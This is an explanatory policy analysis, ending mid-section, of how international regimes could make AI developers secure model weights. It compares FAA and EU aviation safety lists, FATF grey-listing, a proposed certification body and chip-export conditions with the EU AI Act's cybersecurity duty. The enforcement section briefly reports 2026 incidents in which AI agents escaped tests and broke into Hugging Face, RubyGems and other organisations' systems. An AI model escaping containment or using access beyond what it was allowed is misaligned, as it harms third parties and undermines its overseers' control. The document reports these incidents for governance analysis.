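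Airlines from a Category 2 country can continue their existing flights to the United States under closer FAA surveillance, but they cannot add or change services, and airlines that don't yet fly there cannot start. The only exception is that an airline may offer new services with an aircraft and crew hired from a properly supervised carrier in another country. The AI equivalent would be a developer from a poorly graded state renting compute in a well graded one, which would be a good outcome if the weights stayed there.

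The FAA grades only countries that could lose some access to the United States. According to a notice in the official FAA record, since 2013 the agency has dropped a country from the list if its airlines have had no flights to the United States or joint ticketing with American airlines for four years, and its authorities have had no significant dealings with the FAA.

The European Union goes further than a freeze. Under a 2005 regulation, the European Commission keeps an Air Safety List of airlines that may not fly to the EU, or may do so only under restrictions. It can list one airline or every airline that a state certifies. In July 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines. In 2009 it readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and three others that had shown they were safe, but it did not lift the ban on the country's other airlines until 2018.

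### Mexico's downgrade, 2021 to 2023

FAA inspectors examined Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021, according to the trade site ch-aviation. They found several breaches of ICAO standards, but the FAA did not publish what the breaches were. On 25 May 2021, the FAA lowered Mexico's rating to Category 2. AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021) reports that Mexican airlines could no longer open new routes to the United States, and that American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers.

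Mexican airlines kept their existing routes but could not expand, just as air travel was recovering from the pandemic. The freeze also applied to charter companies. According to the NBAA, which represents American business aviation, a foreign charter operator could still request up to 12 flights a year without a certificate. A Mexican operator that flew more often had two weeks to document its past activity to the FAA if it wanted to continue.

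Much of the immediate cost fell on Delta, an American company that owned 49% of Aeromexico. The Points Guy reports that the two airlines had planned about 4,000 flights between the United States and Mexico for June. Delta could no longer put its flight numbers on Aeromexico's share of them. Travel Weekly's *FAA downgrades Mexico civil aviation authority's safety rating* quotes Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, as calling Aeromexico "incredibly safe" and blaming the Mexican regulator for lacking some of the right protocols.

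The FAA restored Mexico to Category 1 on 14 September 2023. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023), the agency had sent teams of experts to Mexico several times over the previous two years to help its aviation authority fix the problems. Mexico's congress had also amended the country's aviation laws that spring. The FAA had downgraded Mexico once before, for about four months in 2010.

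The episode is some evidence that states will carry out threats that hurt their own companies, since the FAA penalised a neighbour and major trading partner for more than two years. This may have been easier because the penalty was mild, and a mild penalty would be less useful for AI. Freezing an airline's routes limits how many passengers are exposed to poor oversight, but freezing the size of a poorly protected data centre does nothing to prevent the theft of a developer's model weights already held there.

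### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies extend its reviews to some 200 jurisdictions. In a mutual evaluation, officials from other governments study a country's laws and visit it. They grade its laws and institutions against FATF's 40 recommendations, and separately grade how well the system works in practice against 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

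A country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF can put it on the grey list of countries under increased monitoring and agree a plan of action with its government. FATF puts the worst cases on its black list and asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. In 2025, the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks may ask more questions about a payment from a listed country, charge more to handle it, or stop dealing with the country's banks altogether. Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that this market pressure explains why listed governments change their laws. Banks can act on the list without finding out which customers are criminals, so well-run businesses in a listed country are affected too.

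A state that sells lax security rules would closely resemble Nauru in the 1990s. The Pacific island, with about 10,000 people, licensed some 400 banks that had no offices or staff there. FATF blacklisted it in 2000 and called for countermeasures the following year. Nauru had few other ways to earn money, but its banks were useless without access to banks elsewhere. It eventually abolished its offshore banks, and FATF removed it from the list in 2005.

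### What a listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund produced the best-known estimate in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), which studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They compared capital inflows in listed and unlisted years, using machine learning to choose which of many other economic factors to control for. Grey-listing reduced inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment alone fell by about 3% of GDP.

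That is a very large effect for a list without formal sanctions, and the estimate may be too high. FATF tends to list countries whose institutions are getting worse or attracting attention, and investors may be leaving for the same reasons. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences that the data capture.

Other studies find smaller effects. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) examined payment messages between banks and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. They found little evidence of an effect on trade or other flows. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) studied capital flows and found no general effect from blacklisting. The studies measured different things over different periods, so these results don't directly contradict the IMF paper. Together, they suggest that a listing often hurts a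 country but doesn't reliably cost it anything close to 7.6% of GDP.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) doesn't fit the IMF average. FATF put it on the grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024. Foreign direct investment rose from about $21 billion in 2021 to $23 billion in 2022 and $31 billion in 2023, according to UN figures. For an economy of about $500 billion, the IMF estimate would imply a loss of some $15 billion a year. Investment might have grown faster without the listing, but high oil prices and the arrival of wealthy Russians were clearly more important. A host state that offers cheap power and plenty of capital for AI data centres could be just as hard to hurt with a poor grade.

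The UAE government still worked hard to get off the list. It set up a dedicated office and a special court for money laundering cases, and raised its fines. Governments evidently care about these grades for reasons that don't show up in investment data. This supports the case for grading, provided that the changes governments make are real.

### Laws on paper

A government that wants a better grade can pass a law much faster than it can train investigators. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But these figures measure laws and institutions, and FATF's report found that results in practice lagged well behind. Trager and colleagues also note that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

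In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients identify the owners in practice, as FATF's rules require. They posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 of these firms in more than 180 countries, asking for companies whose owners nobody could trace. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure from the lists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

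The American case shows that a country can keep a grade after it stops doing what earned it. FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the mark in March 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement.

FATF began to grade results as well as laws in 2013, largely to answer this criticism, and countries can now end up on the grey list because of poor results. This helps, but governments can also produce results for the evaluators, such as a burst of fines and prosecutions. Three months after the UAE left the grey list, a group of news organisations published *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation based on leaked property records. It identified alleged criminals and people under sanctions among Dubai's property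 owners. This makes a clean grade look premature, though it doesn't prove that the reforms failed, because many of these owners had bought their homes years earlier.

A state could quickly copy a foreign security law for AI compute, so an evaluator would learn more from a test like the one in *Global Shell Games* than from checking whether the law exists. For example, the evaluator could hire specialists to try to steal a harmless file from a data centre that the state had approved as secure.

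### Certifying states for AI

Trager and colleagues combine the aviation and finance models. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify states that adopt and enforce them. Companies would answer to their own national regulators. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places this kind of monitoring between self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, and international inspections of large data centres.

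The standards could require each state to issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train or release a model that used more than a set amount of computation. The report suggests 10²⁴ arithmetic operations as an example, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. AI companies that train large models would need a second kind, and would have to show that their systems were secure. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. They would have to account for the chips they bought, protect the models they held against theft, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. The proposal therefore includes a security standard for compute, although it also covers other risks.

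Members would enforce certification through their own trade laws by banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those states. Certification could require these bans, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate. Punishment would then be the default unless members agreed to withhold it, whereas states normally have to agree to punish a cheat, and each prefers to leave it to the others.

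Trager and colleagues admit that this arrangement could unravel. If a major market left, other members would have to cut off a valuable trading partner or give up the rule, and several might prefer to leave too. They also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may be more willing to attach trade penalties to treaties they already intend to keep, so the penalties may not fully explain the result.

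### An imaginary host state

Suppose a small country called Norland has cheap power and a data centre with 40,000 advanced chips. Norland has no security rules and promises customers that no inspector will ever visit. A developer based in a certified state moves its next training run there to avoid the cost of compliance.

The IAIO assesses Norland, finds no licensing law and nobody to enforce one, and refuses to certify it. The developer finishes the run but cannot sell the model in any member state. Selling through a reseller would not help, because the import ban covers the whole supply chain. A software company in a certified state that built its product on the Norland model would lose access to member markets.

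For a company with $5 billion of business in those markets, saving $200 million on compliance is no longer worth the risk of losing access. Certification raises that risk, which is q in the condition K > m + qA. Regulators don't have to detect each of this developer's lapses, because Norland's status is public and the ban applies to everyone who trains there. The developer would stay out of Norland even if it thought members were quite likely to ignore the ban.

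The export ban affects Norland more slowly. Its 40,000 chips keep running, but it can't replace them with newer ones, so its data centre becomes less attractive each year. The government could then pass a licensing law and, since it has no experts of its own, ask the IAIO to inspect the data centre on its behalf. The IAIO would offer this service to small states, but they would still have to impose the penalties themselves.

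Norland could instead look for customers who don't need member markets, and supply them for as long as its chips lasted.

Storage could be another loophole. In one passage, Trager and colleagues say the import rule would require any AI used in a product to be trained in a certified state. A developer could then train its model in a certified state and still keep a copy of the weights in Norland. The proposal would let members restrict exports of models as well as chips, so they could forbid the copy. A security standard would need the export restriction at least as much as the import ban.

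### Making the newest chips conditional

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from exporting such material to states without IAEA safeguards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an equivalent agency for AI, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement's members would export large quantities of the newest AI chips only to states that the agency had found to comply with the agreed safeguards. Belfield suggests that these safeguards could include RAND's security levels.

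The agreement would start with a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. Auditors would later check the records at random, and manufacturers would build security features into the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the scheme only in the last phase.

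Belfield argues that states that regulate frontier AI would not want another state to become a "compute haven" where developers could evade regulation, by analogy with a tax haven, so they would have no reason to sell it chips. Belfield also argues that a haven could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

| | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) |
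|---|---|---|
| What the international body checks | A state's laws and enforcement | Compliance at companies and data centres, with inspections later |
| What an outsider loses | Product sales to members, and possibly chips | Large shipments of the newest chips |
| Who has to cooperate | States with large markets | The few states that make the chips and their equipment |
| When the penalty hurts | As soon as members enforce the import ban | When the existing chips fall behind |

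Under Belfield's scheme, Norland's developer could still sell its finished model anywhere. The only penalty is that Norland would find it harder to host the next one. This takes effect more slowly than the import ban but, unlike the ban, affects a developer with no customers in member states.

### Tracing AI, and defending the ban in trade law

The import ban requires members to know which AI went into a product. A bank might have used a Norland model to write some of its software, and nobody could tell from the code. Trager and colleagues point to timber as a comparison, though they accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Sustainable wood looks much like any other wood, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies every company that handles it on its way to the shop.

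Members could make the task manageable by focusing only on the few companies that train frontier models. Each company could declare where it trained them and let its national regulator check the records. This would cover most direct sales. A small company that secretly used an uncertified model might escape detection, but its purchases would be unlikely to pay for a large data centre in Norland.

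Chips are easier to track. They are physical objects that few companies make, and the newest AI chips account for fewer than one in several hundred thousand of all chips produced. Belfield describes how a chip could help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded request and measures how long the response takes. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. Moving the chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds to the round trip, not the few microseconds that the paper mentions, so the method should work better than Belfield claims. It does not show how well the weights on the chip are protected.

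An import ban also has to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Trager and colleagues think it could. Trade agreements allow measures that are necessary to protect life or essential security, as long as they are not an excuse for protectionism. The agreements also favour rules based on international standards. A WTO panel would weigh how important the aim was, how far the ban served it, how much trade the ban blocked, and whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim. Trager and colleagues note that it is debatable whether existing trade law covers AI at all.

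Grading whole states could be the proposal's weak point, as a trade dispute over shrimp suggests. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as requiring nets that let sea turtles escape. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. It objected in part that the ban kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets merely because the boats fished in an uncertified country's waters. The United States revised its rules to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the Appellate Body upheld the new rules in 2001.

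The operator of a well-protected data centre in Norland could make the same complaint as the operators of those boats. The obvious answer is to let the operator prove the data centre's security to outside inspectors, as Garuda proved its safety to the EU. This would put less pressure on the host state to change its laws, but it would keep the weights safe, which is the standard's purpose. A ban with this exception would probably stand a better chance at the WTO. The risk from losing there has also fallen since the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, because a losing state can now stall a case by appealing.

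### Great powers and political grades

Belfield expects an agency of American allies, without China, because the US and China are rivals, Americans fear espionage, and China is angry about existing chip controls. Trager and colleagues would also accept a smaller club as a start. Its members could agree faster and would share sensitive information more readily, but outsiders would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate.

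China could weaken both schemes from outside. A developer shut out of member states could still sell in China's large market, and Chinese companies could sell AI chips to Norland. Belfield replies that the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that China would need years or decades to replace it. But if Norland could buy Chinese chips that were good enough for its customers, the chip agreement's threat to withhold better ones would be much weaker.

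The United States is an even bigger problem because it has no licensing system for frontier models or data centres, so an honest IAIO would have to refuse it a certificate. Belfield counted a presidential order on AI among the foundations of the scheme, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If the scheme excluded the United States, it would lose the largest supplier of advanced chips and much of the market, but if it made an exemption, it would lose its credibility with everyone else.

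A narrower standard might avoid this dilemma. Trager and colleagues call for licensing that covers many kinds of risk, which the current American government is unlikely to accept. But the government wants to prevent the theft of American technology, as the San Francisco Declaration shows, and it might agree to a standard that only protected chips and weights.

Even willing states don't yet regulate the same things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions address similar subjects but diverge on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define the general-purpose models they cover, only the EU and South Korea use the kind of numerical threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest. ICAO can grade aviation authorities because states agreed on the standards beforehand. An AI body without such standards would have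 to use its own judgement, and a state with a bad grade could reasonably suspect that the grade was politically motivated.

The existing regimes offer some evidence on how political grades become. Israel spent nearly four years in Category 2, when its airlines could not establish new services to the United States, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. The FAA was evidently willing to mark down a close ally. FATF, however, clearly finds large states harder to list than small ones such as Nauru. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put the country on either of its lists in the following two years, despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

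Trager and colleagues would give the most advanced AI states guaranteed seats on the IAIO's board, as the IAEA does for nuclear states, and balance them with other countries and independent experts. This would help keep powerful states in the organisation, but it would also give them more influence over their own grades. A published formula, like the one the Paris port authorities use to grade flags, would be a better safeguard, and so would publishing the findings. The FAA never told the public what was wrong in Mexico, so outsiders could not check whether the downgrade was fair. An AI certifier would also be tempted to withhold its findings, and would have a better reason to, because a list of a data centre's weaknesses would help thieves.

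### Facilities that nobody declares

A state could keep its certificate by showing inspectors one data centre and hiding another. Iraq did something similar with its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded by accepting information from national intelligence services and checking it independently. The agency limits access to a few staff and punishes leaks, so that governments can share what they know without exposing their sources. Trager and colleagues recommend the same approach for the IAIO but expect states to withhold some information anyway.

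A large training site is difficult to hide. Belfield estimates that the biggest training runs could need five gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people. Satellite images can show the buildings, and a chip registry would show if tens of thousands of chips had gone missing. Together, these make secret sites a fairly manageable problem for frontier model training.

It doesn't work as well for a security standard, because a copy of the weights fits on a few ordinary storage drives, and running the model takes far less hardware than training it. A developer could put a copy in a server room that no one could identify by satellite. Inspectors would have to trace it through the developer's own records of who copied the weights and where they went, which are kept at its headquarters, probably in another state.

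Inspections also create a security risk, because someone who checks how a company protects its models may learn how the models work or how to steal them. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspections of the leading developers to their home governments, which already have access to many of these secrets. The international body would judge the government's system without entering the most sensitive sites, so it would have little evidence for checking that government's assurances.

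A state could also declare a site and still keep inspectors out, because the certification proposal covers only civilian AI. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Norland could sign a contract with its own army and classify the data centre's most valuable tenant as military. Members could refuse to certify a state that lets commercial developers train at military sites, but they would first have to find out who the tenant was.

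## The EU AI Act's security duty and developers outside Europe

The EU's AI Act already requires a company that offers one of the most capable models to Europeans to protect that model against theft, wherever the company has its headquarters and data centres. The EU imposes this duty without grading any state. A company that moved to Norland would still have the duty unless it stopped offering the model in Europe.

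The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce it until a year later. By early December 2026 it had questioned several developers but had found none of them in breach.

### Who falls under the Act

*Article 2* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu with the 2026 amendments, covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers outside the EU. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Its provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under the company's own name. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether free or paid.

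Under the Act's preamble, a developer can place a model on the EU market by offering access over a network as well as by offering downloads. An American developer that gives European users access through servers in Iowa has therefore placed its model on the EU market, even if no copy of the weights has left the United States.

The security duty applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

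Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and keeps a copy for ten years. It also answers questions from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU, but the representative has no control over the provider's data centres.

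### What counts as adequate protection

Article 55(1)(d), as printed in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The preamble mentions theft, leaks and unauthorised releases, and suggests securing weights, algorithms and servers. Neither passage specifies which attackers the protection should stop, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether RAND's security levels SL2 or SL4 are adequate.

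The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers may rely on a code to show compliance until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) exists.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter sets its own security goal by stating which attackers it means to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the developer expects. A draft had made RAND's SL3 the minimum security level, but the final text names no level.

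ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists multifactor authentication and strict control of user accounts among the required measures. The developer must also keep a register of every device and location where it stores the model's weights, encrypt them, and restrict physical access. It must vet staff who could reach the weights and have outsiders test its defences. The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat and calls for sandboxes, sealed-off environments that a running model should not be able to leave. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims, and they need not protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

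The register of locations is particularly useful against regulatory arbitrage. A developer that kept a poorly protected second copy of its weights in a lenient jurisdiction would have to list that copy or falsify the register.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

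Meta still has the same legal duty, but has to show by other means that its protection is adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If that is how the office judges them, refusing to sign does little to reduce what a developer has to do.

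### Fines and withdrawal

The Commission can demand documents, and if it still has doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation gives it serious grounds for concern. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation. Because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover, a company can't lower it by booking its European sales through a small subsidiary.

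A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it in the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600 million. It would lose €4 billion in sales every year by leaving the EU market, so the fine alone wouldn't drive it out.

The developer would lose less than its European sales, however, because it would no longer have to pay for serving those customers. If it keeps a quarter of those sales as profit, leaving costs it €1 billion a year, still more than the fine. If it keeps less than 15%, leaving costs less than the maximum fine, and a developer that expected that fine every year would do better to leave. The same is true of a developer with little business in Europe. If only 2% of the €20 billion came from the EU, even its total European sales would be €400 million, less than one maximum fine.

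The cap on fines is never lower than €15 million, which affects small companies most. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, of which €10 million comes from Europe, a single fine could equal a year and a half of European sales. Such a company might well avoid Europe until it had grown.

A developer that stays in the European market must still decide whether to comply. Suppose adequate protection would cost the large developer €300 million a year. It would pay this to avoid a fine only if it saw at least a 50% chance of the maximum fine every year. It would pay to avoid losing a year's European profit of €1 billion if it saw at least a 30% chance of that loss. Withdrawal is therefore the stronger threat, if the developer believes the Commission would order it.

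Many AI developers lose money today and value Europe for the profits they expect later. For them, current earnings understate the cost of leaving.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect just after the first serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

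The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered outside testing, monitoring after release, and security against physical, human and AI-related threats. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so the figure of 30 often given in news reports mostly concerns copyright. The AI Office did not send the security requests to every leading developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

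In September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of stronger measures, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission also admitted that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an earlier incident. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI's models had escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

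In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and it sent more questions on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security practices. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

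Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone or restricted any model.

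Four months is too little time to judge the Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Musk's social network X in December 2023, under the EU's law on online platforms, and took two years to fine it €120 million. At that pace, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028. The incidents also involved agents escaping from tests, so the cases may reveal more about the rules on risk assessment and reporting than about protecting weights from theft.

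The AI Office is small for the task. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people. In October, an AFP article in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, put the total at only about 125. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told AFP that this was far too few.

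### Models used only inside a company

The Act does not apply to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, or to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. It does cover testing "in real world conditions", which it defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks into another company's servers by accident doesn't clearly fit that definition.

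Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when something enters the market. The Commission disagrees, saying that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Regnier told AFP that the Commission could act from the testing phase if a provider lost control of a model and this affected the EU's internal market.

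The Act's text gives some support to the Commission's reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the article binds providers of general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of a provider implies that the company places something on the market. The Commission's reading is therefore strongest for a model that is later released in Europe, or for a company that already sells other models there, and weakest for a developer that sells nothing in the EU.

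A company could also keep a model permanently to itself. The preamble says that a model is not placed on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exempts a model that helps engineers design the next commercial model. A thief would gain as much from stealing such a model as from stealing a commercial one, and probably more if it were more capable than any model on sale.

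### Checking security from Brussels

The security duty covers weights stored outside Europe, because Article 55 has no exception for copies abroad. It is much harder to verify how a developer protects weights there.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission examine a general-purpose model through a network connection or its source code, but does not expressly allow it to enter the provider's buildings. Even with that power, the Commission would need the American government's consent to visit an American data centre. Fortune reports that the Commission can also interview company staff, although it can't easily compel employees in California to talk.

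The Commission therefore depends on what developers tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as how much compute a company uses.

The Commission could still use access to the EU market to enforce the security duty at data centres outside Europe. If a developer refused to admit an independent security auditor to those data centres, the Commission could treat the developer's evidence as insufficient and threaten to restrict the model. The Act seems to allow something close to this, but as of early December the Commission had not publicly tried it.

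### Withheld launches and pressure from Washington

A developer can avoid the duty for a particular model by not releasing it in the EU. AI companies have withheld products from the EU before, mostly because of other laws. Google released its chatbot Bard there months later than in the US, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions about it. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the models directly.

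The Act protects Europeans least when a developer keeps a dangerous model off the EU market, because a thief can still use the model against them.

Resellers offer developers only a limited way around the security duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. It would then owe the security duty for weights it may not control, and could hardly fulfil it without the developer's help, so a careful reseller would avoid such a model.

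The developer's home state may also decide to withhold a model. According to AFP, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses it access for an evaluation, but if the provider's own government has forbidden that access, the company has to break one law or the other.

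The American government also threatens the EU more directly. Soares reports that when the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025, weeks after the fine against X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the platform rules, from entering the United States.

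The Google decision shows that the Commission will still impose large fines under pressure. Withdrawing a leading American model would harm Europe more than imposing a fine. The EU official who spoke to AFP conceded that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers because it depends on American technology. Developers know this too, so the 30% chance of withdrawal in the example above looks rather high. A restriction on new customers, or on one model with a close substitute, would harm Europe less, and developers might find the threat easier to believe.

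### Whether European rules become world practice

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that the EU's large market lets it set rules for the world without a treaty. Companies comply to keep access to the market, and if a separate European version costs too much, they follow the European rule everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rule, partly because their own companies already comply. The usual evidence comes from privacy law.

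This argument applies unusually well to model security because, unlike a filter on a chatbot's answers, protection for a model's weights can't be limited to European users. A thief who copies the weights in Iowa has the same model that runs in Frankfurt, so a developer that sells in Europe has to protect every copy. The developer can still offer Europeans an older or smaller model and keep its best one for other markets.

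Several developments in AI support Bradford's view. Most leading American developers signed the Code, and xAI accepted its security chapter while criticising other parts. Companies also care who writes the next version, and MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among those pressing for industry-led standards. Some laws outside the EU resemble the Act. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, and a 2025 California law makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights.

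This evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is an online form for requesting the documentation that the Act requires. It shows compliance in Europe, but not a change of practice elsewhere. In May 2025, two months before the Code was published, Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its weights under a policy dating from 2023. The Code drew on such company policies, so some of the apparent European influence on American developers was in fact their influence on the Code. California may also have copied the companies rather than the EU.

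The EU has also made its law less attractive to copy. In July 2026 it amended the Act and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but not those for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. American hostility to European regulation is more consistent with the selective cooperation that Lancieri and colleagues expect than with Bradford's prediction.

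The size of the EU market is therefore likely to lead developers that want European customers to follow the security duty for the models they sell in Europe. Other developers have much less reason to follow it. The EU is also using diplomacy. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk cites, Brussels renewed its push for a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the November midterms.

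## American chip controls and the data centres of the Gulf

A developer that sells nothing in Europe can ignore the EU's security duty, but it still needs advanced chips. Almost all of these fall under American export law, even when a factory in Asia makes them for a buyer in the Gulf. The United States could therefore require buyers to protect model weights as a condition of supply. In January 2025 it issued a rule that did so, but dropped it four months later without enforcing it. The controls it has enforced since then are mainly meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and their published terms contain little about how a data centre should guard model weights.

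### How American law follows a chip

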